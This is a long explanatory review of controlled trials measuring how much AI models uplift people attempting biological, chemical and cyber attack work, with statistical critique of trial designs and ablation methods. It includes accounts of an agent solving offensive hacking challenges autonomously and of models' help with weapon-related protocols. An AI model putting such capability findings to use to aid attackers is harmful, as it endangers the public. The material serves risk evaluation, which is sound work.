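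On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Expert scores exist for three other benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on two of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and nobody tested them with a model.

Models gave no advantage in one long virology task, where participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. This was the task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so they had less need to search the literature. If that explains the result, some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly. The result is harder to interpret because the models sometimes refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally left something out.

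The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in written work. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. The Institute grades these protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It checked this scale by trying selected protocols in a laboratory.

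Transformer reported this result as making success "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of people could write a feasible protocol unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 54%, an uplift ratio of 2.7. If half could do it unaided, the rate would rise to 82%, a ratio of 1.65.

### Attack plans

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate written attack plans from 527 participants playing attackers. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531.) Each type of weapon had three groups of 35 to 49 people. Only the radiological plans met the criteria for "material uplift", which required a gain both in writing a plan from scratch and in revising one.

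The chemical weapons result shows that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor measure of uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans, slightly more than in the radiological ones, yet the chemical plans did not meet the criteria. Revising them with the model improved them somewhat on practical matters but not on the science. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons found significant changes in opposite directions. The three negative verdicts therefore mean only that the model did not meet strict criteria, not that it had no effect. Before release, Amazon retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the tests until the model no longer exceeded the limits.

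An earlier study by RAND found no significant difference between plans that teams wrote with and without models. It had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has tested successive models in trials where people write plans or protocols. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, on acquiring biological weapons, it reported an uplift ratio of 2.53. Zhang and colleagues say this result contributed to the decision to give the model stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants.

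The 2026 trials are still small. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. But nobody produced a complete protocol.

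An earlier group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 critical errors, so people appeared to do worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance, as could part of Mythos Preview's apparent lead over Opus 4.6.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged the results to be consistent with those from earlier models. Comparing models this way can help detect a sudden jump in capability, but if each model were slightly better than the last, a series of such comparisons could miss a large total gain. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't measure how much the model adds beyond internet access.

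Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. All ten had doctorates and worked alone on plans involving new chemical agents. The company describes the uplift as moderate overall and as significant compared with the control group. Pairing each chemist who had the model with each one who didn't gives 21 pairs, and the chemist with the model must score higher in at least 20 of them for a standard two-sided rank test to reach the 5% level. A trial this small can therefore detect a difference only if the two groups' scores barely overlap, and one unusually good or bad chemist in the control group could decide the result. In a separate biological trial, five teams of three used the model to plan attacks, and every plan had critical gaps.

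Mythos 5, from June 2026, is the newest model in these trials. In September Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as better at novel scientific reasoning. The Mythos 5 results are therefore more likely to understate what people can do with Anthropic's models now than they were in June.

### Cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best controlled trial in cybersecurity, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that imitates a complete attack on a computer system. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert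 attackers.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimated effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, because AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift.

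Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither figure is statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helps weaker participants finish, their slower times are included in the comparison and may make the speedup from AI look smaller than it is. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, so this trial was closer to testing the public products than the laboratory trial was.

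The table sets the main results side by side. They can't be averaged, because they measure different outcomes on different scales.

| Study | People compared | Outcome | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 with models, 76 with internet only | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Same people | Completing cell culture | 68.8% against 55.3% | One-sided p = 0.059 |
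| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 5 with a model, 5 with internet only | Laboratory task at first attempt | 3 against 1 | Too few people to estimate size |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with models or internet only | Accuracy on biology benchmarks | Over 17% against about 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts, with models or internet only | Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
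| Gupta and colleagues | 35 to 49 per group for each weapon type | Specialists' ratings of attack plans | Material uplift for one weapon type of four | Pass or fail under a strict rule |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 with it, 10 with an older model, 6 with internet only | Critical errors in a protocol | 4.3, against 6.6 with the older model | Significantly better than internet only |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 7 with the model, 3 with internet only | Ratings of chemical plans | Moderate uplift | Very small arms |
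| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, half with models | Completing the easiest attack chain | +18 points for novices, +5 for technical users | Generally not significant |

### Why the results disagree

The most obvious explanation, that models can help with text but not with physical work, accounts for only part of the pattern. Some of the evidence supports it. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold equipment and what healthy cells look like. But the trial's clearest gain was in cell culture, which depends heavily on hands-on skills. Models helped less with cloning, where part of the difficulty was getting the right information. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The cybersecurity challenges involved no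 physical work, and hardly anyone finished the harder ones.

Newer models can't explain the gap between the two largest studies of novices in biology, because Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others. Model generation matters much more for how long a result stays valid. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that, after the cybersecurity trial, they gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which a model can run commands itself. With Claude models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

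This test had no human participants. Its models were newer and could also act on their own instead of only giving advice, so the results don't separate the effects of those two changes. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Still, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program could now complete the challenges. If they are right, a randomised trial that found little uplift on the harder challenges was out of date within months. Repeating that trial with new participants and these agents would probably show a large effect.

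Prompting skill is harder to assess. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience testing or prompting models, while those in the laboratory trial had received a four-hour introduction. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, which suggests that many could have used the models more effectively. But in the laboratory trial, people who used models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), and uploading more images made no apparent difference.

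Those figures don't show that prompting skill is unimportant. Participants chose how much to use the models, and the ones who were struggling may have asked more questions. Sending more messages also doesn't mean writing better ones. A trial could settle this by giving a randomly chosen group extended training in how to use models, without teaching them any biology.

Low completion rates also make the disagreement look sharper than it is. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The observed rate was much lower, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Cell culture is a better test because more than half of the participants succeeded. Its odds ratio was about 1.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.5. The interval in the computer-based study starts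 at 2.63, so a true odds ratio of 3 would be compatible with both results. Chance could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The best explanation is that some measures give credit for partial work and others count only success. In Anthropic's trial, protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors with the older model and 4.3 with the newer one, a substantial improvement. But a single critical error makes the procedure fail, and neither group produced a complete protocol, so a count of complete protocols shows no improvement. The laboratory and cybersecurity trials show a similar pattern, with more progress through the early stages and little or no measurable gain at the end. Grading didn't find a large effect in the Amazon study, but it can detect help that a count of finished work would miss.

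An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a task has ten steps, and success at each is independent of the others. Without a model, a novice has a 70% chance of completing each of the first nine steps and a 10% chance of completing the tenth, so the chance of finishing is 0.4%. A model raises the chance to 80% on each of the nine easier steps but doesn't help with the hard one, so the chance of finishing more than triples, to 1.3%. In a trial with 76 people in each arm, researchers would still expect only about one success with the model and none without it. They would see better progress at nearly every step but no convincing difference in completion.

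If a later model also raises the chance of passing the hard step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to 10.7%, eight times the rate with the earlier model. Real steps are not independent, and a model may help most people with one step and mislead them at another. But the example shows why finding no uplift in completed work gives little reassurance if people are already getting further and a single step is holding them back. Cloning may have been such a step in the laboratory trial, since models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Checking whether newer models still make those mistakes would be more informative than estimating the average effect of the 2025 models again.

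### Whether experts gain first

Most of these trials recruited novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the laboratory trial, argues that this is the wrong group to study because uplift to experts matters more. A trained person already has practical skills, can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, so may need help with only one or two missing pieces. If so, experts would become dangerous before novices did, and a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late. Hong and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a model's mistakes, which could explain why models have done better when trained researchers used them.

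Some results support the objection. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, the model gave more capable help to people with more expertise. In the tests of Mythos Preview, experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, while biologists without experience of weapons or defence did not. This last comparison shows that experts perform better, but not that they gain more from the model. Anthropic also says that credible routes to catastrophic harm are accessible to experts, so their plans might have been feasible without the model.

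Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that elite teams with AI in a hacking contest completed up to 4.1 times as many challenges as elite teams without it, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. The data come from Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls them perhaps the largest controlled dataset of their kind, covering 120 teams with AI and 958 without. But teams chose whether to compete with AI rather than being assigned at random, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with, or may have built better tools around their models.

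In the cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which did assign AI at random, novices instead gained more than technical participants on the easiest chain. They compare this to the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, in which AI helps the weakest performers most. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of how people work out what unfamiliar software does, likewise found that novices reached expert-level comprehension with AI, but concluded that experts were still essential for checking the results. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. In a separate exercise with Mythos 5, some generalist biologists outperformed specialists.

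These findings are easier to reconcile if the group that gains the most from a model is not assumed to be the first to become dangerous. Novices have more room to improve, so they can gain more percentage points and still fail at the end. An expert may gain little but already be close enough to success for that to suffice. Trials also tend to measure success in novices and time saved in experts. Saving time makes people who can already do a task more productive, but it doesn't enable others to do it.

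The number of people in each group matters too. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at something dangerous from 30% to 40% for 20 experts who attempt it, and from 0.1% to 0.5% for 1,000 novices. The experts would produce two additional successes and the novices four, even though each expert gains 25 times as many percentage points. With only 100 novices, most of the additional danger would come from the experts. The best reply to the objection is therefore that even if experts gain first, a small gain among novices can matter more because there are so many of them. But this depends on how many novices would try, which a trial can't measure.

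The objection is most persuasive for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited differently from models, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner in the laboratory. The Los Alamos participants had no laboratory experience. Running the same eight-week tasks with trained biologists, randomly assigned within their own group, would test the claim directly. Many might finish the tasks unaided, so the trial would need either harder tasks or measures of speed and errors as well as completion.

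## Testing the model alone and changing the human partner

The trials described so far keep the kind of person the same and vary whether they have a model. Evaluators can also keep the model and change the person, or test the model alone, which helps explain where uplift comes from. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did much better with models than without, but a trial with only those two arms can't show whether they copied the models' answers or added reasoning of their own.

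### Running the model alone

A study arm in which the model works alone can help show how the person affects the result. If the pair does better than the model alone, the person is contributing something. If the pair and the model do equally well, the person is probably just relaying the model's answers. If the model does better alone, the person is making the result worse, perhaps by asking unclear questions or rejecting correct answers.

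Zhang and colleagues found that on most of the benchmarks with data, the best model working alone scored higher than every human group, including novices with models. They give these figures for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | −23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | −18.3 points |
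| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 points |

On the pathogen test, synergy (the pair's lead over the better partner alone) was at most 0.2 points, because the best model must have scored at least as well as the average one. But novices without models scored 10.4% on the same test, so the uplift was about 31 points. A model can therefore provide large uplift with little or no synergy.

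Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is the only one of the four benchmarks where people clearly seem to have added something, but the evidence is thin. The study used 18 of its questions, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers and the best model's rate to about four. A few participants also found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

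Novices also beat the average model on the long virology task, but that result reflects refusals more than what people contribute. Two of the four models tested there refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal scored zero.

Novices may have done worse than the models themselves for several reasons. They spread their questions over many models, so they weren't always using the best one. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the answers, which is generally sensible but can lead a beginner to reject a correct answer. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the novices because it uses the model that turned out to score best, while a user has to choose a model before seeing any scores.

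When the model alone and the pair score the same, the person may still have changed some of the answers. Suppose each gets 60 questions out of 100 right. The person may have copied every answer from the model, or may have corrected 15 of its mistakes and changed 15 of its right answers to wrong ones. Evaluators can tell which happened by comparing the results question by question.

On written tasks, a user could match the model's solo score just by copying its answers. If that score is higher than the pair's, an uplift trial understates what the same people could do if they trusted the model more. A newer model's solo score can also show that a trial is out of date. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with 2025 models scored 27.7%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% alone in June 2026, so a novice who copied its answers would have done about twice as well.

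Tests of the model alone are also fast. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. Speed is the main reason to use model-only tests before a release, when there is rarely time for an eight-week laboratory trial.

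Tests of the model alone can't measure uplift directly, because they don't measure any change in a person's performance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores to those of experts with PhD-level training. This shows whether the model can answer questions that experts find hard, but not whether a novice would know what to ask or could act on the answer.

The number of attempts also affects the comparison. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but the extra attempts are only useful if someone can tell which one worked. In a hacking challenge, the computer system usually shows this at once, so a person who can recognise the good answer among ten contributes almost nothing. That skill contributes a lot when the answer is a biological design, which may take weeks of laboratory work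 to check. Evaluators should therefore give the model alone and the pair the same number of final answers, or report the results for one attempt and for several separately.

### Changing the person's expertise

If a model can supply specialist knowledge, people without that knowledge should do nearly as well with the model as specialists do. This comparison matters for safety policy because Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

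Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5 on a beneficial task, designing a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. It formed six teams, each with one biologist with PhD-level training and one expert in using language models, and gave them 16 hours. The biologists on three teams were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The company concluded that access to the model seemed to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be near the threshold.

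Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better. If specialist knowledge made no difference, at least two generalist teams would finish above every specialist team 20% of the time, since this happens in four of the 20 possible rankings of three generalist and three specialist teams. Even if all three generalist teams had finished on top, luck alone would produce that result 5% of the time, or 10% in a test that also allows for all three specialist teams finishing on top.

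The result is better evidence against a large specialist advantage. If specialist teams would beat generalist teams two times in three when both had the model, a result at least this good for the generalists would occur about 8% of the time under a simple statistical model of rankings. If specialists would win four times in five, the figure would be about 3%. So any advantage specialists still had on this task was probably not overwhelming.

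It is much harder to tell whether the model removed the advantage, because Anthropic reports no group that worked without the model. The invented scores below (out of ten) show the problem.

| Possible situation | Specialists without model | Generalists without model | Specialists with model | Generalists with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model closes a gap | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| There was no gap to close | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

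In the first situation, the model adds four points for generalists and one for specialists. In the second, it adds one point for both. Anthropic's exercise could measure only the last two columns, which are the same in both situations. There are reasons to doubt that specialists would have been far ahead without the model. The task may have rewarded broad knowledge or good planning, and the biologists may have differed in ability for reasons unrelated to their specialism.

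The missing arm matters less for deciding whether the model can replace a specialist. The natural comparison is between generalists with the model and specialists without it. Anthropic gave the model to both groups, but if generalists can match specialists who have the model, they can presumably match specialists who don't, provided that the model doesn't make specialists worse. Six teams provide only weak evidence, but the design is better suited to testing substitution than to measuring uplift.

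It is also weak evidence about novices, because all six biologists had advanced training and each had a partner skilled at using models. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In chemistry tests of the same model, experts got more capable help from it, which suggests that expertise still matters in some kinds of work.

### Estimating two abilities at once

The people in these exercises differed in how well they knew the subject and in how well they worked with a model. Anthropic tried to keep skill with models constant by giving every team an expert in language models. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, instead estimate the two abilities separately for each participant.

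The study used existing data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both stages drew on the same 396 questions, so some people answered a given question alone and others answered it with a model.

The method is based on item response theory, which researchers also use to score school tests. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that someone who happens to get hard questions doesn't look less able. The two basic equations are:

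Chance of a correct answer alone = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Chance of a correct answer with a model = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here θ is the person's ability when working alone, and κ is the same person's ability when working with a model. The question's difficulty is β, and γ is the change in that difficulty when a model is available. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

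For example, suppose two people both have a solo ability of 0.5 and face a question of difficulty 0.5, for which γ is zero. Each has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone. With a model, the first person's ability is 2 and the second's is 1, so their chances rise to 82% and 62%. A trial that selected participants by their knowledge of the subject would treat them as identical, although one gains 32 percentage points and the other 12.

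Three answers are too few to measure anyone's solo ability precisely, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there is little data about that person. This makes the group results fairly reliable, but Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about particular individuals.

They then checked whether a second ability was needed by comparing this method with a simpler one that gives each person a single ability. The version with two abilities was clearly better at predicting answers it hadn't been fitted to. The correlation between ability alone and ability with a model was 0.34, so people who did well alone tended to do well with a model, but with many exceptions. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. Their data are more precise, so 0.34 may exaggerate how separate the two abilities are.

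People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama alone 39%. Access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16, so Llama helped considerably even though it scored lower alone than the average person did.

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them from the person's own score, so here they count as uplift differences. Adding the 24-point gain with GPT-4o to the solo human score of 55.5% gives about 80%, roughly 9 points better than GPT-4o alone. People score higher alone than Llama does, so the synergy with Llama is the full 16-point gain. These figures are approximate because the estimated gains are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and the solo scores are not.

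A pair can show this kind of synergy without working out anything that neither could have found alone. If people's mistakes were unrelated to Llama's, at least one of the two would be right about 73% of the time. A person who always chose correctly between their own answer and Llama's could then score that high, slightly above the pairs. But nobody chooses perfectly, and some questions are hard for both, so choosing well probably explains only part of the gain.

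A stricter test includes only cases where both the person and the model would probably have been wrong alone. In these cases, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than a strategy of always relying on the more accurate partner for each question. This is the best evidence in the study that people and models can together produce answers that neither would have reached separately, but the effect is much smaller than the headline gains.

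Comparing conversation with one-way advice helps show where the gains come from. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. On average, the pairs still did better than either the people or the AI working alone. But they gained only on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In the conversational data, however, people improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone.

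Conversation may account for this difference, since it lets people ask follow-up questions and notice contradictions. But the two experiments also used different AI systems, tasks and participants. Randomly assigning people to either a conversation or fixed advice from the same model would test this better. The same experiment would be useful for studying dangerous capabilities, because a novice who can't question a model's instructions will act on its mistakes.

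The people who gained most from conversation tended to write messages that took account of what information the model already had and what they needed to supply. This skill predicted success with a model but didn't reliably predict success alone. It was not randomly assigned, so something else about these people might explain the result. Still, the result suggests that uplift trials should measure both participants' knowledge of the subject and their skill at working with models. The average participant's gain may be a poor estimate of how much a model would help an attacker who is unusually good at working with one.

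Both models date from 2024 and the questions were harmless, so the method is more likely to apply to dangerous capabilities than the effect sizes are. A model that already answers 95% of questions correctly leaves at most five percentage points for synergy, and a person working with it has more opportunities to spoil right answers than to correct wrong ones. This may partly explain why the novices in the biology study so often did worse than the models.

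To use the method, an uplift trial would also need a different design, in which each person attempts several tasks both with and without a model, and different people attempt the same tasks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues put each person in only one arm, so nobody can estimate both abilities for the same participant. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people worked under both conditions, which is far too few to show how the abilities vary. The most practical way to try the method would be a set of short computer-based tasks with a few hundred participants.

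### Work that needs hands

A language model working alone scores zero on a bench task because it can't do the physical work. The task needs a person, but anyone who could follow instructions might have done just as well. We therefore learn very little from this score about how the model and the person divided the intellectual work.

Evaluators can learn more by testing the model on the parts of the work that don't require physical labor. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. Evaluators can also test design separately if a laboratory then makes what the model designed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the models bound to five different targets. Such evidence is stronger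 than an expert's opinion of a design on paper, but someone still had to run the experiments.

Another option would be to pair the model with an operator who carries out its instructions and makes no decisions. Comparing this arm with novices who use the same model would show how much the novices' own judgement helps or hurts. Choosing the operator is difficult because a trained technician would quietly fix mistakes in the instructions, while an untrained one might fail because of clumsiness rather than bad advice.

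Laboratory robots carry out experiments more consistently than people do. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston for six months. The model designed experiments on producing a harmless fluorescent protein and used the results to design more, testing over 36,000 reaction mixtures. It reduced the cost of the protein from a previous best of $698 per gram to $422.

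This shows that a model can direct a long series of real experiments, so its lack of hands is no longer a fixed limit. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the model, because testing 36,000 mixtures might lower the cost even if ordinary optimisation software chose them. To measure that, researchers would need to give human scientists or such software the same laboratory and number of experiments, and compare the results.

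OpenAI has since included a simulated version of such work in its safety testing, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Sequitur Research, which designed the test, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to complete several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without guidance once it had started.

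This test comes closer than any of the others to a model-alone arm for laboratory work. Its main limitation is that a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought to include. Real cells die for reasons nobody can identify, and practical experience helps most with such failures. Researchers could check the simulation by having skilled and unskilled people attempt the same work in it and in a real laboratory. If the unskilled people did much better in the simulation than in the laboratory, the simulation would be leaving out what makes the real work hard.

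The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. Success would therefore be evidence about people who own or can get access to such a facility, but little evidence about a novice with basic equipment. People with such a facility would contribute mostly money and access instead of skill, and a trial that selects participants by their scientific training would miss that contribution. OpenAI has not yet set a level of performance on this test that would indicate worrying uplift.

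## Removing or replacing the model's contributions after the fact

Trials and model-only tests show how much a model helps people in general. When evaluators instead have the record of one finished piece of work, such as a novice's chat logs, they can use counterfactual ablation to find out which parts of the model's help the result depended on. They remove or replace part of the model's contribution, let the work continue from there, and measure how the result changes. This works fairly well when all the participants are software, but it involves more guesswork with people, because nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they read an answer.

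### How ablation works

Evaluators start by splitting the record into units. A unit can be a single message, a subtask such as choosing materials, or a tool. Smaller units show more precisely where the model helped, but removing one message may change nothing if the model repeats the advice later.

Evaluators then restore the work to the point just before the chosen unit, remove or replace the unit, and let the work continue. They have to do this many times, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. They then compare the success rate of these continuations with that of continuations that kept the unit.

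Comparing the altered runs only with the original run, instead of with other continuations that keep the model's contribution, can overstate that contribution's effect. Suppose two software agents repaired a faulty program, and evaluators want to know whether the twelfth message mattered. They rerun the work from that point, and it succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with the message and nine of 20 without it, so the message adds 25 percentage points to the success rate. Comparing the runs without the message to the original run alone would put the increase at 55 points, because the original run succeeded. But the evaluators picked that run because it succeeded, and the same work fails 30% of the time even with the message.

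Twenty continuations of each kind are also too few. The approximate 95% interval for the 25-point difference runs from −5 to +55 points. With 100 of each and the same success rates, it would run from +12 to +38 points.

Ablation has several variants, which answer different questions.

| Variant | What evaluators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the unit and put nothing in its place | Did the result depend on this help? |
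| Substitution | Replace the unit with the work of a weaker source, such as an older model | Did the help have to come from this model? |
| Replay | Send the recorded prompts to another model and grade its answers | Would another model have given better advice? |
| Withholding | Run new attempts in which people have the model at every stage but one | At which stage does the help matter? |

Deleting the model's message tends to exaggerate the model's importance, because someone who gets no answer will usually look elsewhere. Suppose the repair succeeds 70% of the time with the message, 45% with nothing in its place and 65% with an older model's message. The message's estimated contribution is then 25 percentage points by deletion but only five by substitution. A developer deciding whether to release the newer model mostly needs the second figure.

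Replay is the cheapest variant, but it measures only the quality of the answers, not what people would do with them. Withholding is expensive because it needs new participants, but it keeps the main strength of a controlled trial because researchers can randomize which participants lose access to the model and at which stage.

### What the laboratory transcripts show

SecureBio and RAND re-examined the records of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues to find out why models had made no detectable difference to how many novices finished. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how they reconstructed participants' timelines and read their conversations with the models, looking first at the cloning task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. Both choices require only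 a computer, so models might have been expected to help.

Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if 44 people had what they needed and then failed at the lab work, which would make lack of practical skill the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several candidates, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and reclassified people by what they had used in their last attempt.

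| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The success rate at the bench therefore appears to be 12 of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 of 56 (21%) that the original coding implied. More people went wrong in choosing materials (27) than at the bench (17). Bench work was still a serious obstacle, since 59% of those who reached it with the right materials and method failed there.

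Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%", and their caution is justified. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. Classifying people by their last attempt could raise the figure, because participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who used the right materials, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. If five people did this, counting them as having chosen correctly would lower the bench success rate to 12 of 34, or 35%. The 95% interval for 12 successes out of 29 is also wide, from about 26% to 59%.

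The share of the remaining failures that a model could prevent depends on which skills people lacked. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. If those estimates are right, novices in an eight-week trial had time to learn the manual techniques but not how to diagnose such failures. The estimates are based on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on an experiment.

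### Better answers and what people do with them

Newer models give better advice on this work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors that the trial's models made and handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more, because beginners often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

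Findings about models' mistakes often go out of date this quickly. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their trend estimates, 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that had largely disappeared were failures of capability. For example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake in 2023, while the recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

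But better answers don't prove that the people in the laboratory trial would have succeeded. Thirty-one participants requested materials and then used the wrong ones or the wrong method. If a better model had corrected all of them, and they had then succeeded at the bench as often as the other 29, about 13 more would have finished, raising the total from 12 to 25 of the 77. If they would have failed at the bench anyway, the total would still be 12. The transcripts can't show which is closer to the truth.

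A better model would not necessarily have corrected all 31 either, because they would have had to ask it the right question, believe the answer and act on it. A different answer early on would also have led to different questions later, so the recorded prompts soon stop matching what a person would have sent.

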